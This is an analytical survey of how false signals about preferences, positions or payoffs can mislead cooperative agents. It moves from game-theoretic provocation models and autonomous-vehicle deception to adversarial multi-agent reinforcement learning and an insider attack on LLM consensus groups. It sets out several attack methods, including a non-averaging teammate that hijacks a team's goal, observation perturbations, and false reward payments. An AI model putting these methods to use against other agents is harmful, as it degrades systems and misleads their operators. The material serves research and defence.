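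Real sensors are imprecise, so a car may misjudge whether the other has already made its decision. Let *p* be the probability of this mistake, and suppose a follower that makes it will drive on. A leader that passes then risks a collision with probability *p*, whereas yielding costs it 1.8 seconds. Yielding is better when

10,000 × p > 1.8

or when *p* is above 0.018 percent. Below that level, the leader goes first. Above it, a second equilibrium appears in which the leader gives way, along with a mixed one in which it nearly always does. The leader is this timid because the researchers set the collision penalty at 10,000 seconds. With a penalty of 100 seconds, the threshold would be 1.8 percent, and a small lie would matter much less.

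The follower can exploit this caution in two ways. It can falsely announce that it has already decided to pass, or it can misreport its position, which is harder to detect. Averaging two honest cars' measurements of a position reduces the error, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. A follower that shifts its report by 0.2 metres moves the average by 0.1 metres and leaves the spread of the measurements unchanged. Each car's sensor is normally accurate to within about 0.2 metres, so the false report looks like an ordinary reading.

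In the simulation, the follower started between 0 and 20 metres behind the leader, and the researchers averaged 30 random trials for the uncertain conditions. Honest sharing reduced unnecessary yielding and the risk of collision. The 0.2-metre lie made the leader yield over a wider range of distances and raised the chance of a collision when the cars were about 15 metres apart. At that distance their paths only just stop conflicting, so a small error determines whether the follower calculates that it has to slow down. The researchers conclude that lying can be worse for traffic than no communication.

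The safety result is less solid than the result about delay. Thirty trials are few for measuring something as rare as a collision, and the researchers describe the increase without stating a rate. Under their payoffs, a selfish car has no reason to lie at 15 metres, because it loses nothing by yielding there. Even at 5 metres the lie saves it only 0.9 seconds, which is worthwhile only if lying raises the probability of a crash by less than 0.009 percentage points. A malicious car, or one that lies by habit, is therefore a more plausible cause of the extra collisions than a selfish car that calculates its payoffs.

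A bad reputation also hurts a different agent in chicken than in the stag hunt. In chicken, if a third party told the leader that the follower never gives way, the leader would yield and the follower would save 0.9 seconds. In the stag hunt, the subject of a false hostile signal lost everything it would have earned.

### What later studies have added

Two studies have taken up the same problem since Li and colleagues presented their work at a conference in 2024. *Decision-Making under Deception at Intersections* (2026) also treats lying as a choice a car makes for its own benefit. Each car in the model weighs efficiency, comfort and safety according to the cars' positions and how likely the other car is to be lying. In simulation, cars limited the harm from deception by calculating the equilibrium to decide when to yield.

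*Strategic Coalition-Based Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles Under Deceptive Behaviour at Intersections* (2026) extends the problem to four vehicles. As misreporting became more common, the best decision switched abruptly between patterns. Cars with fixed rules did not adapt to these changes and became either inefficient or more likely to make conflicting moves. Grouping cars by the direction they came from led to far fewer unsafe simultaneous movements than letting each car decide alone. These results add support to the finding that lies at intersections do harm, but they are also evidence that cars can limit the harm if they allow for lying.

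Neither study falsifies anyone's disposition, and nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with other cars or in another simulator. One likely reason is that vehicles have no standard way of sending an SVO angle. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) explains that in the European system, regular awareness messages report position, speed and heading, and a second type of message warns of hazards and accidents. The attacks it lists therefore involve false vehicle states, manipulated timing, replayed messages, false identities and vehicles that don't exist. For example, a leading car might report a false speed so that the car behind brakes too late.

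Vehicles may also come to share their intentions. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) found, in tests that combined a vehicle with simulation, that this made connected driving more resilient when an attacker delayed the messages. The researchers tested delays, which are a different problem from false intentions. Neighbouring cars can use a car's shared plans when messages arrive late, but sharing plans also gives an impostor more information to forge.

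Natural language would give attackers many more ways to misstate preferences. *SafeCoop* (2025) examines vehicles that describe the road to each other in words, and defines an attack as any manipulation of a message that degrades the victim's driving. A sentence such as "the van behind you never lets anyone in" would fit that definition, and it could be sent to a car that has no field for an angle.

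### What simulated traffic leaves out

The 2023 experiment assumes that every car starts out knowing everyone's true angle, but on a real road nobody has this information about human drivers. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, argue that a self-driving car can hardly ever infer a person's social preferences in the few seconds of an encounter, and that drivers can't communicate them directly. The estimates of Schwarting and colleagues, which became accurate only during the merge itself, suggest that this is too pessimistic for longer interactions but about right for brief ones. A car with only a rough estimate might give more weight to a report of someone's preferences, because it has little other evidence to check the report against. Its designers might also leave dispositions out of its decisions,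 and then a false report about them would have no effect.

Valiente and colleagues also separate selfishness from aggression, since someone who drives aggressively may still care about other people. Human drivers also change their behaviour in response to the cars around them. Zhang, Xue and colleagues simulate traffic in two dimensions, and every surrounding car uses the same frozen network and differs from the others only in its angle and situation. Their results show that a false angle can change how trained cars behave, but the 2.4-point figure can't be used to estimate how many trips would fail on a real road.

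Unlike people, the frozen network also never becomes suspicious. *Aligning with Human Values* (2025), which examines whether automated driving systems should sometimes deceive human drivers for their own benefit, found that in the most pronounced cases trust collapsed in up to 36.9 percent of drivers. A driver who stops believing such signals is no longer misled by false ones but also loses the benefit of true ones.

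## Are agents that care about others more exposed than agents that do not?

In the 2023 traffic experiment, a false angle could not have misled a car that ignored its neighbours' angles. This suggests that caring about other agents, or even modelling them, is a weakness. Whether it is depends on how an agent's beliefs about others affect its decisions.

### Two routes into a decision

The first route is prediction. An agent's best action usually depends on what the others are about to do, and the agent works that out partly from what they want. The second route is valuing. An agent that cares about others also needs to know what is good for them, because their outcomes count towards its own utility. Both routes appear in the value of an action *a* once we include the SVO weights:

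value(a) = Σ_b μ(b) × [cos(φ) × own(a, b) + sin(φ) × other(a, b)]

Here μ(b) is the probability that the subject will take action *b*, own(a, b) is the agent's own reward, and other(a, b) is its estimate of the subject's reward.

The argument that caring agents are more exposed starts from the premise that an adversary can change a choice only by changing something the choice depends on. For a selfish agent, φ is 0, so sin(φ) is 0 and the choice doesn't depend on the estimate of the subject's reward, though the adversary can still attack μ. A caring agent uses both μ and the estimate, so the adversary has a second thing to falsify. An agent that doesn't model others uses neither, so no claim about anybody's preferences can affect it.

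The premise is hard to dispute. It is less clear that an agent with more routes also suffers more harm.

### A gift that does harm

Suppose a victim with an angle of 45 degrees can give the subject something at a loss of 1 to itself. An adversary has convinced the victim that the gift is worth 3 to the subject, but it actually harms the subject by 1. The subject doesn't have to do anything, so the victim has nothing to predict and only the second route matters. The victim makes the same kind of mistake as a neighbour who spends an afternoon trimming a hedge that its owner was trying to grow.

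The victim gives because it expects a utility of 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 3, or 1.41. In fact, it and the subject each lose 1, so their total falls by 2. A selfish agent would have kept its money whatever it heard about the subject's wishes, leaving the total unchanged.

The victim doesn't have to be certain. If it assigns a probability *p* to the gift being worth 3 and 1 − *p* to it doing harm, the subject's expected gain is 4p − 1. The victim gives when

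4p − 1 > 1 / tan(φ)

| Victim's angle | Probability above which it gives |
|---|---|
| 0° | never gives |
| 30° | 68% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 60° | 39% |
| 90° | 25% |

Below about 18 degrees, the victim refuses even if it fully believes the claim. Above that, the more the victim cares, the less convincing the lie has to be. A complete altruist gives even when it thinks the claim is probably false, because it puts no weight on what it loses by giving.

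An adversary can also tell the opposite lie and make the victim withhold a gift that really is worth 3. The pair again loses 2, since their total stays at 0 instead of rising to 2. But a selfish agent would have withheld the gift anyway, so the lie only makes the caring agent do as badly as a selfish one. In this example, the victim does worse than a selfish agent only if it gives harmful help.

### Caring can make an agent harder to turn

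Caring about others can protect an agent when the attack works through its predictions. In the stag hunt, the prosocial agent kept cooperating after a false "hostile" label that made the selfish agent stop.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cares moderately about its partner is more exposed to lies than one that cares a lot or not at all. A claim about the partner can change the move of a player between 14 and 34 degrees, but not that of a selfish player or one above 34 degrees. Cooperating with a defector lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. A player at 25 degrees considers the first worthwhile but not the second. If an adversary convinces it that a hostile partner is cooperative, it defects, and the pair's total payoff falls from 5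 to 2.

A player that always cooperates is easy to exploit without any lie, because its partner can defect every time and collect 5. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of research on agents that influence each other's rewards, cites a similar warning by Hughes and colleagues. They gave agents an aversion to unequal outcomes and noted that agents without guilt can exploit agents that have it.

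### What an agent gives up by ignoring others

A selfish agent avoids the harmful gift only because it never gives anything. Let *h* be the share of claims about the gift that are true. An agent at 45 degrees that believes every claim changes the pair's total by an average of

2h − 2(1 − h) = 4h − 2

The pair is therefore better off with the gullible agent than with the selfish one as long as more than half of the claims the agent hears are true. If nine in ten are true, the average gain is 1.6. An adversary would need fewer lies to make caring a net loss if it could save them for the gifts that do the most harm.

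The traffic experiment fits this reply, since the car that lost the most trips to false angles still completed more than its rivals.

Agents with no concern for others have weaknesses too. An agent trained to beat an opponent has no reason to care how the opponent fares. AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that such agents did well against normal opponents and even random ones, but extremely badly against opponents trained to exploit them, though those opponents did not look challenging to human observers. Selfishness protects an agent from false claims about what would be good for others, but not from other agents' actions.

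### Fujimoto and Pedersen's three weak points

Fujimoto and Pedersen argued in their 2021 working paper that cooperative AI has vulnerabilities of its own. They pointed to three techniques modelled on human social intelligence.

Teammates can work out a shared belief from information that all of them can see. This belief lets each agent know what the others think, but an adversary that corrupts it misleads the whole team at once. The agents can't discover the error by comparing their beliefs, because they all hold the same one.

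An agent in a large crowd can't model everyone individually, so another technique is to respond to what its neighbours do on average. An adversary that falsifies this average doesn't need to deceive the agent about any particular neighbour.

The remaining weak point in Fujimoto and Pedersen's approach is that it uses social-dilemma payoffs to decide whether to cooperate. They proposed a misattribution attack that targets this use of the payoffs, but did not test it.

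Their one experiment, the trading game with 12 items and 12 signals, tested another kind of false belief. Each player's belief about its partner is a list of 12 probabilities, one for each item the partner might hold. The researchers applied perturbations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to these lists during training, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The perturbations look large, since a player that knows nothing about its partner's item would give each item a probability of about 0.08.

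An item is a private fact, like a card in someone's hand, and a player learns nothing from it about how its partner weighs other people's outcomes. The disturbance also came while the players were still learning what their signals meant. The experiment is therefore evidence that false beliefs can stop agents from learning to cooperate, but it didn't test how easily an adversary could mislead agents that have already learned.

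Fujimoto and Pedersen marked the manuscript as a preliminary draft and asked readers not to cite it without permission. They last revised it in December 2021 and do not seem to have published a peer-reviewed version since. It is best read as an early proposal with one small test of a related idea.

### How one teammate can replace a team's goal

A mathematical proof in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) provides stronger evidence for the valuing route. The paper studies agents that try to maximize their team's average reward, although each agent sees only its own reward. They have to learn what is good for the team from each other's messages.

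Each agent keeps an estimate of the team's average reward for every situation and joint action. At each time step, it moves this estimate slightly towards the reward it has just received. It then sends the estimate to its neighbours and replaces it with a weighted average of its own estimate and theirs. Repeated averaging spreads information about everyone's rewards through the team without any agent revealing its own rewards. The agents adjust their policies to increase the team's estimated reward.

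The adversary is a team member that sends its estimates like everyone else but never averages in anyone else's. Suppose a team has two honest agents, whose estimates for some action start at 0, and an adversary that holds its estimate at 1. If the honest agents weight all three estimates equally, theirs rise to 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 in the first three rounds. After ten rounds, they are within 0.02 of the adversary's.

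The honest agents' own rewards pull their estimates back, but the algorithm shrinks these corrections over time while the averaging continues at full strength. Figura and colleagues prove that every agent's estimate of the team reward ends up as the best available fit to the adversary's reward alone, which the adversary can invent. If the adversary lied about its reward but still averaged like the others, its lie would normally count for only a third of the estimate in a team of three.

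The honest agents end up pursuing the adversary's objective while trying to serve the team. An agent that learned only from its own reward would not use the team estimate, so this attack could not affect it. In this case, caring about others does create the exposure. The attack is also close to misattribution, because the victims still care about the team but acquire a false belief about what benefits it. That belief even covers their own share of the team's reward.

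The proof applies to one basic algorithm with a single adversary and estimates that are linear functions. The honest agents don't know that an adversary is present, and the algorithm has no step for rejecting suspicious estimates.

*Optimization under Attack* (2025), which studies adversaries in systems of agents that solve problems together, cites the same result and summarizes earlier work as showing that cooperative multi-agent learning is more vulnerable than single-agent learning. But a lone learner has no teammates to care about or depend on, so this comparison can't separate the effect of caring about others from the effect of depending on them.

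Language-model agents can face a similar problem when they must agree on a decision. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) describes a malicious group member that chooses both what to write and which position to declare. The attacker learns a model of how its neighbours change their positions, then uses reinforcement learning on that model to find messages that keep them divided. This takes fewer resources than training on the real group. The attacker exploits the honest agents' willingness to consider what others say, but it aims to prevent an agreement, whereas Figura and colleagues' adversary dictates one. The honest agents may never form a false belief about anyone's disposition.

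### When teammates see different things

Most attacks on trained teams don't involve preferences. The teammates work towards a common goal, and the adversary changes what they observe or tell each other about the scene.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests two attacks that make teammates see the scene differently, across 22 tasks. In the first, the adversary trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then searches for small changes to the observations that make the predictions fail. As few as 1,000 time steps of recorded observations can be enough to train the network. In the second, the adversary can't read the observations, so it shifts each agent's observation in a direction perpendicular to the shifts it gives the others. Two robots trying to intercept the same target might then head for different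 places.

Some of the tasks have versions that differ in how much the agents depend on each other. In these tasks, agents collect food on a grid, and in the highly cooperative version they can collect it only if they all act at once. The table shows how much the first attack lengthened each episode when it could change each number in an observation by up to 0.2.

| Grid and field of view | Ordinary version | All agents must act together |
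|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, whole grid | 52% | 104% |
| 8 × 8, two squares around the agent | 32% | 139% |
| 10 × 10, whole grid | 12% | 23% |
| 10 × 10, two squares around the agent | 14% | 66% |

The delay at least roughly doubled in every pair. The pattern was less regular for larger changes, and the longest delay, about 285 percent, occurred in an ordinary version. In several tasks the delay stopped growing as the changes got larger, possibly because the episodes reached their time limit.

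The two columns differ in how much the agents need each other, and the comparison doesn't involve the weight they put on each other's rewards. A selfish agent that couldn't collect food alone would also suffer when its partners went to the wrong place. So some of the vulnerability of cooperative teams comes from the task and would remain if the agents stopped caring about each other.

Attacks on messages also do more damage when agents rely on each other for more information. Standen and colleagues found that their attack was generally more effective against teams that shared their full observations than against teams that had learned to send their own signals. In half of thirty scenarios, it had the greatest impact of the attacks they compared, improving on the others by 42 percent on average. That figure measures the attack's advantage over other attacks, not the drop in the teams' performance.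 Some teams did better under attack, which the researchers took as a sign that those teams had not been trained well.

Other attacks had much clearer effects. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) studied agents that share their neural networks' internal representations and found that a message indistinguishable from an honest one could severely degrade performance. Chelărescu cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues in the combat game StarCraft II, where manipulating one team member's observations lowered the team's win rate from 98.9 percent to 0.

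An adversary can also mislead a team without changing any observation or message directly. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, the adversary is a team member that learns which of its actions most affect the others. It could score well on an ordinary measure of mutual influence just by copying its teammates, so the researchers remove the part of the measure that rewards it for following them. A second program learns which action by each teammate would do the team most harm in the long run, and the adversary tries to provoke those actions. The attack worked against simulated teams and a swarm of real robots.

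The victims in that study have fixed policies, so the adversary exploits how they have learned to respond to a teammate. This is closer to the prediction route than to the valuing route, although the victims may not have explicit beliefs about what the adversary will do.

None of these experiments varies how much the victims care about others. Researchers could vary this using McKee and colleagues' method of training agents towards different angles. They could then send the same false signal to selfish and caring agents in the same game, and compare the two kinds of agents' losses with each other and with what each kind earned before the attack.

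### When agents pay each other to cooperate

Agents can also respond to what others want without caring about them. In some training methods, one agent can add to another's reward when it approves of what the other has done. The recipient then has a selfish reason to take the giver's wishes into account.

Chelărescu found good reasons to use such payments, which had helped learning agents achieve nearly the best possible collective reward in games where other methods got stuck. But an agent that accepts payments also lets others influence what it learns. In one game, apples grow back only if the players leave enough on the trees. Chelărescu suggests that an agent that can give unlimited gifts could reward the others for exploring too little, then keep most of the apples for itself. In 2021, this kind of deception was still largely unstudied.

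In *PIMbot*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since tested attacks on robots that can reward one another. In their Escape Room game, a robot earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while a set number of other robots pull a lever. A robot loses 1 when it moves. A robot that cares only about its own reward has no reason to pull the lever unless another robot rewards it for doing so.

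In one attack, the adversary sends its teammates a constant false payment of 50, five times the reward for leaving the room. The robots had some success while they explored during the first 1,800 episodes, but their final success rate was close to zero. According to the researchers, the payment drowns out the other rewards, so the robots stop improving their policies. Another, simpler explanation may be that a robot can earn more by staying in the room than by leaving, if the payment arrives at every time step.

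The false payment misrepresents what the adversary wants its teammates to do, so the adversary is lying about its own preferences rather than a third party's. The recipients are also selfish in the SVO sense, because they maximize their own reward, including any payments. This weakens the contrast between caring and selfish agents, because accepting payments gives a selfish agent a vulnerability similar to the valuing route: another agent's professed wishes now affect its reward.

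An adversary can also refuse to help. When one robot stood still, the success rate fell to zero in groups of two and in groups of four where three had to pull the lever. In groups of four where only two had to pull it, the other robots opened the door and still achieved the best total reward.

The researchers' most flexible attack adjusts both the adversary's payments and its actions during training. They tested it on agents trained with Reciprocators, a 2024 method based on mutual rewards. This method is different from the Bayesian Reciprocator. The table gives approximate success rates.

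| Game | Without the attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 3 of 4 robots at the lever | over 80–90% | near 0 |
| Escape Room, 2 of 4 robots at the lever | over 80–90% | below 30% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 to 4 agents | nearly 90% | below 10% |
| Stag hunt, 2 to 4 agents | up to 80–90% | near 0 |

Some of these very large falls would have happened even if the adversary had not manipulated the other agents. In this stag hunt, all the agents have to hunt the stag together, so nobody catches it if even one agent hunts hares. The Escape Room with two robots at the lever is more informative. One idle robot did no lasting harm there, but the flexible attack brought success below 30 percent, which suggests that the adversary did more than withhold its own help. The comparison is imperfect because the idle robot's teammates had trained with an older payment method. Against agents trained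 with that method, the flexible attack also had little effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a further test, the adversary ignored the payments it received but kept paying the others. It consistently earned more than its teammates. The team also learned faster. With four robots, it reached the best total reward after 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000, and with two, after 12,500 instead of 20,000. Li and colleagues explain that robots which all respond to each other's payments keep changing their behaviour, and one robot that doesn't respond gives the rest something stable to adapt to. But this works only because the others still respond to payments. If every robot ignored payments, none would have a reason to pull the lever, and the door would stay shut.

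## When can a third party's message turn two rational players against each other?

An adversary can spoil a stag hunt with a worthless label if the hunter believes the label is 90 percent accurate. Knowing who sent the label and what the sender stands to gain may not protect the hunter. In Baliga and Sjöström's model in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), two players know what an outsider wants and how it chooses its messages, yet they fight more often when it speaks than when it is absent.

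The messages are *cheap talk*, which means sending one doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff or commit anyone to anything. The outsider, whom the two economists call an *extremist*, can only speak in public and can't change anyone's payoffs.

### A game in which fear spreads

Two players, A and B, choose at the same time between a hawkish action, such as sending troops to a disputed border, and a dovish one, such as keeping them at home. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give each player these payoffs:

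| | The other is hawkish | The other is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −c | µ − c |
| Dovish | −d | 0 |

*c* is what a player loses by being aggressive, µ is what it gains by attacking a dovish opponent, and *d* is what it loses by being dovish when the other attacks. Both players know µ and *d*, but each knows only its own *c*. For example, let µ = 2 and *d* = 6, and let *c* be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

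A player with a cost below 2 is always hawkish and one with a cost above 6 is always dovish, whatever they expect the other player to do. A player with a cost between 2 and 6 wants to do whatever the other does, so Baliga and Sjöström call it a *coordination type*. Two coordination types who knew each other's costs would be in a stag hunt, with the dovish action as the stag. No player cares about the other's payoff, so these players are cooperative only in the sense that most of them would like both sides to be dovish.

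If the other player is hawkish with probability *p*, being hawkish earns 2(1 − p) − c on average and being dovish earns −6p. Being hawkish is better when

c < 2 + 4p

or, in general, when c < µ + (d − µ)p. Because *d* is larger than µ, a higher *p* makes more players hawkish. The actions are then *strategic complements*: aggression by one player makes aggression more attractive to the other.

The 20 percent of players who are always hawkish make others hawkish out of fear. Since *p* is at least 20 percent, a player with a cost below 2.8 should be hawkish too. That raises *p* to 28 percent, so players with costs up to 3.12 should also be hawkish, and so on. The players who are always dovish start the same process in reverse. They keep *p* at 60 percent or less, so everyone with a cost above 4.4 should be dovish, which lowers *p* further. The two processes meet at a cost of 3.33. A third of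 players end up hawkish, although only a fifth would be if they were sure that the other side was dovish.

### What the extremist announces, and when

The extremist belongs to A's side and knows A's cost but not B's. It has the same payoffs as A, except that when A is hawkish, A bears a cost and the extremist gains, say, 1. It therefore wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish, and both players know this. Before they choose, it publicly announces "Hawk" or "Dove".

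With these numbers, the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe works out as follows:

| A's cost | Announcement | A's choice | Chance that B is hawkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.4 | "Dove" | Hawkish | 35% |
| 3.4 to 4.4 | "Hawk" | Hawkish | 60% |
| 4.4 to 10 | "Dove" | Dovish | 35% |

Suppose A's cost is 4. Without an extremist, B is hawkish a third of the time, so A chooses to be dovish, which loses 2 on average, rather than hawkish, which loses 2.67. If the extremist says "Hawk", B infers that A is about to be hawkish, because the extremist has no reason to say it otherwise. B then becomes hawkish too unless its cost is above 6, so the chance that B is hawkish rises to 60 percent. A expects this and would now lose 3.6 on average by being dovish and 3.2 by being hawkish, so A chooses to be hawkish, as B expected.

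The extremist doesn't always say "Hawk", because it also suffers when B is hawkish. If A's cost is 1, A will attack anyway, and provoking B would lower the extremist's average payoff from 2.3 to 1.8. If A's cost is 7, A will stay dovish even after a provocation, and the extremist's payoff would fall from −2.1 to −3.6. But if A's cost is 4, saying "Hawk" turns A from dovish to hawkish and raises the extremist's payoff from −2.1 to 1.8.

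"Dove" is also bad news. B learns from it that A is not one of the hesitant players with costs between 3.4 and 4.4. Those players would all have been dovish without an extremist. Among the remaining players, 38 percent are hawkish, compared with 33 percent when there is no extremist. B becomes slightly more hawkish in response, and so does A. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

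In the example, the chance that both players are dovish falls from 44 percent to 36 percent, and the chance that both are hawkish rises from 11 percent to 18 percent. A's average payoff falls from −1.44 to −1.63 and B's from −1.44 to −1.91. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the extremist's presence makes both players worse off, whatever their costs, because each wants the other to be dovish. This holds even for an A who shares the extremist's taste for conflict.

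### Why the players don't ignore it

The players know what the extremist wants, but B does not know A's cost and learns something about it from the announcement. A learns nothing about itself, but responds because it knows that B will.

The announcement has to be public. If it were private, the extremist would always tell B whatever made B most dovish, so B would learn nothing from the message and ignore it. A would know that B had not reacted and would have no reason to react either.

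Neither player gains by being the only one to ignore the announcement. If B has a cost of 4, it loses 6 by ignoring "Hawk", because A attacks, but only 4 by reacting. But there is also an equilibrium in which both players ignore the extremist. Baliga and Sjöström discuss Fromkin's argument that terrorism can always be defeated because its victims can refuse to respond as the terrorists want. If both players could agree in advance to ignore the extremist, it would lose its influence.

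Players find it harder to agree on restraint after a provocation. "Hawk" shows that A is a coordination type, so both sides could in principle still be dovish. But even a player that intends to attack wants the other to be dovish, so an appeal for calm is not evidence of peaceful intentions. A leader who fails to answer a provocation may also lose office for looking weak. If B's reward for answering "Hawk" with aggression is large enough, then under some technical conditions the only equilibrium left is the one with provocations.

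The extremist's power also depends on what it knows. An extremist that doesn't know A's cost may provoke B into attacking while A stays dovish, which is the worst outcome for the extremist. This gamble is more likely to benefit the extremist when tension is already high. A second extremist on B's side can raise or lower the chance of peace, because it reveals something about B and may make A harder to frighten. With the numbers used here, it lowers the chance again, from 36 percent to 33 percent.

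The players can do much better when they communicate directly. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström consider a population in which no player is always dovish. Without communication, everybody attacks. If the gain from attacking a dovish opponent is small, an exchange of messages can make peace almost certain. Players with middling costs say "Hawk", because doing so lets them learn what the other side will do next. Players who say "Dove" then no longer have to fear opponents with middling costs, which stops fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström did not know how far such an exchange could counteract a provocateur.

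Park and Campbell (2020), in *Bargaining and War*, adapted the game to two players with unequal stakes. Both consider whether to press the leader of a neighbouring state to give up risky weapons, and the player the leader could harm more is more likely to act. This suggests that an adversary should first consider frightening the player with more to lose, although the leader in this game is both the target of the players' action and a possible source of messages.

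### Harm without deception

A player that follows Bayes' rule and knows the sender's strategy can't be misled on average. B puts the probability that A will attack at 100 percent after hearing "Hawk", which happens 10 percent of the time, and at 38 percent after hearing "Dove". Weighted by how often B hears each message, these beliefs average 44 percent, which is how often A attacks. The extremist has made A more aggressive, and B's beliefs accurately reflect that.

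"Hawk" shows that A was reluctant to fight and had to be provoked, not that A is hostile by nature. Baliga and Sjöström apply this to attacks on India by militants whom they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. They read the attacks as moderately good news about Pakistan's political leaders, since leaders who are already determined to fight don't need to be provoked.

The model describes an adversary that harms two players without causing a misattribution. To give B a false belief about A on average, the adversary needs B to be wrong about the sender or the channel. Suppose an impostor takes over the extremist's microphone and says "Hawk" regardless of A's cost, while B believes that the real extremist is speaking. B is certain that A will attack, but A, expecting B's reaction, attacks only if its cost is below 4.4, which happens 44 percent of the time.

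| | Both dovish | One hawkish | Both hawkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extremist | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Real extremist | 36% | 46% | 18% |
| Impostor that always says "Hawk" | 22% | 51% | 26% |

The impostor does much more damage than the extremist, and part of the damage comes from B's mistakes. A player B with a cost of 5 attacks and loses 3.88 on average, but would have lost only 2.64 by being dovish. If B found out that the voice always said "Hawk", the word would carry no information, and the chance of peace would return to 44 percent.

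The worthless label in the stag hunt worked the same way as the impostor, because the hunter misjudged how often the label was right. An adversary that has a real extremist's knowledge and whose motives are known can still do harm, but it has to be selective about when it acts.

### When aggression makes the other side back down

The result reverses if µ is larger than *d*. If the two numbers are swapped, attacking a dovish opponent gains 6 and being attacked while dovish loses only 2. Being hawkish is then better when c < 6 − 4p, so the more a player expects the other to attack, the less willing it is to attack. The actions are *strategic substitutes*, as in the game of chicken. Players with costs between 2 and 6 want to do the opposite of what the other does.

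A hawkish extremist has no influence in this game. It wants A to attack, but any message that made B more hawkish would make A back down. The extremist would therefore always send the message that keeps B calmest, and B would learn nothing from a message that never changes.

A dovish extremist, or *pacifist*, can influence this game. It dislikes aggression by A so much that it wants A to be dovish even if B attacks as a result. Baliga and Sjöström call its message a peace rally and compare it to the Cold War campaign for unilateral nuclear disarmament, which accepted the risk of giving in to communism. With the swapped numbers, the pacifist holds a rally when A's cost is between 3.6 and 4.2. B infers that A will back down, so it attacks unless its own cost is above 6. A foresees this and backs down.

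The pacifist wants less aggression from both players, but its message makes A worse off and B better off. In general, such a message can make peace more or less likely. In this example, it raises the chance that both sides are dovish from 33 to 34 percent and lowers the chance that both attack from 18 to 16 percent.

The pacifist fails to influence the players in the original game for a related reason. When actions are complements, a message that makes B more hawkish can only make A more hawkish too. A pacifist would never send such a message. It would call for peace whatever it knew, so its calls would carry no information.

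An adversary therefore needs to know which game its victims are playing. Baliga and Sjöström show that provocation still works if there is a small chance that B will back down when A becomes more aggressive. This chance even makes the extremist more eager to provoke. If the chance is too large, A no longer expects B to fight back and provocation stops working.

*Fomenting conflict* (2024) finds a similar obstacle in a war of attrition, where two sides fight until one gives up. Information meant to keep one side in the fight weakens the other side's reason to continue, so the conflict may end early and leave the sender worse off than if it had said nothing. A sender that can commit beforehand does better by releasing noisy information late.

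### What people did in a laboratory

*Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017) tested the model with 200 people in 13 sessions at a university in Mexico City. Each session began with 12 paid rounds, and a computer drew new partners and roles each round. Relative to mutual peace, a player gained 10 points, before costs, by attacking a dovish opponent and lost 85 by being attacked while dovish. Costs ranged evenly from 0 to 95, so 79 percent of players were coordination types. In theory, half of all choices would be hawkish without a third party.

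Some groups had a third player who saw Player 1's cost and sent a public message naming one of the two actions. In some sessions the third player was a provocateur, who earned most when Player 1 attacked a dovish Player 2. In others it was a peacemaker, who earned most when Players 1 and 2 were both dovish. Everyone knew the third player's payoffs. In equilibrium, only the provocateur's messages should affect the other players' choices.

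The senders did not behave as the theory predicted. About half of the provocateurs' messages were hawkish, compared with about 11 percent under the equilibrium strategy, and the messages were not clearly related to Player 1's cost. Peacemakers sent hawkish messages 9 percent of the time. Player 2 could therefore learn almost nothing about Player 1 from the messages, but both players reacted to them. The table shows the estimated share of hawkish choices, adjusted for each player's cost.

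| | New players | Players who had first played 13 rounds without a third party |
|---|---|---|
| No third party | 36% | – |
| Provocateur, hawkish message | 46% | 49% |
| Provocateur, dovish message | 23% | 37% |
| Peacemaker, hawkish message | 57% | 30% |
| Peacemaker, dovish message | 15% | 29% |

New players made hawkish choices twice as often after a hawkish message from the provocateur as after a dovish one. The 57 percent figure is the least certain, because new peacemakers sent only 15 hawkish messages. Experienced players ignored the peacemaker's messages, as the theory predicts, but the provocateur's messages still changed their share of hawkish choices by 12 percentage points.

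The sender's motives made little difference to new players. They were somewhat more hawkish after a dovish message from a provocateur than after one from a peacemaker, but chance could explain the gap. This suggests that naming a message's source may not protect its readers, though the players had only a few rounds to learn whom to distrust.

Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain the reaction with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a public suggestion can become a *focal point*, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because somebody has drawn attention to it. Fully rational players could not use an empty message in this way, because without information the game has only one equilibrium. But once most people reacted to the message, it made sense for each player to react as well. If others attack 46 percent of the time, a player interested only in points should attack when its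 cost is below 10 + 75 × 0.46, or 44.5, which is the case for 47 percent of players. If others attack 23 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 29 percent. The observed choices were close to both figures.

The provocateurs gained little from this influence. Overall, players made the hawkish choice 34 percent of the time with a provocateur and 36 percent without a third party, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The provocateurs' dovish messages calmed people about as much as their hawkish ones alarmed them. A provocateur that always sent the hawkish message might have caused more conflict, or players might have stopped listening. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that provocateurs may have mixed their messages to seem unbiased.

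The experiment is evidence that a third party's words can change whether people cooperate, even when the words carry no information. It is weaker evidence about misattribution, because the message named an action and included nothing about either player's preferences. A player who expected an attack may have thought the opponent was following the crowd.

### Judging an attacker by its first attack

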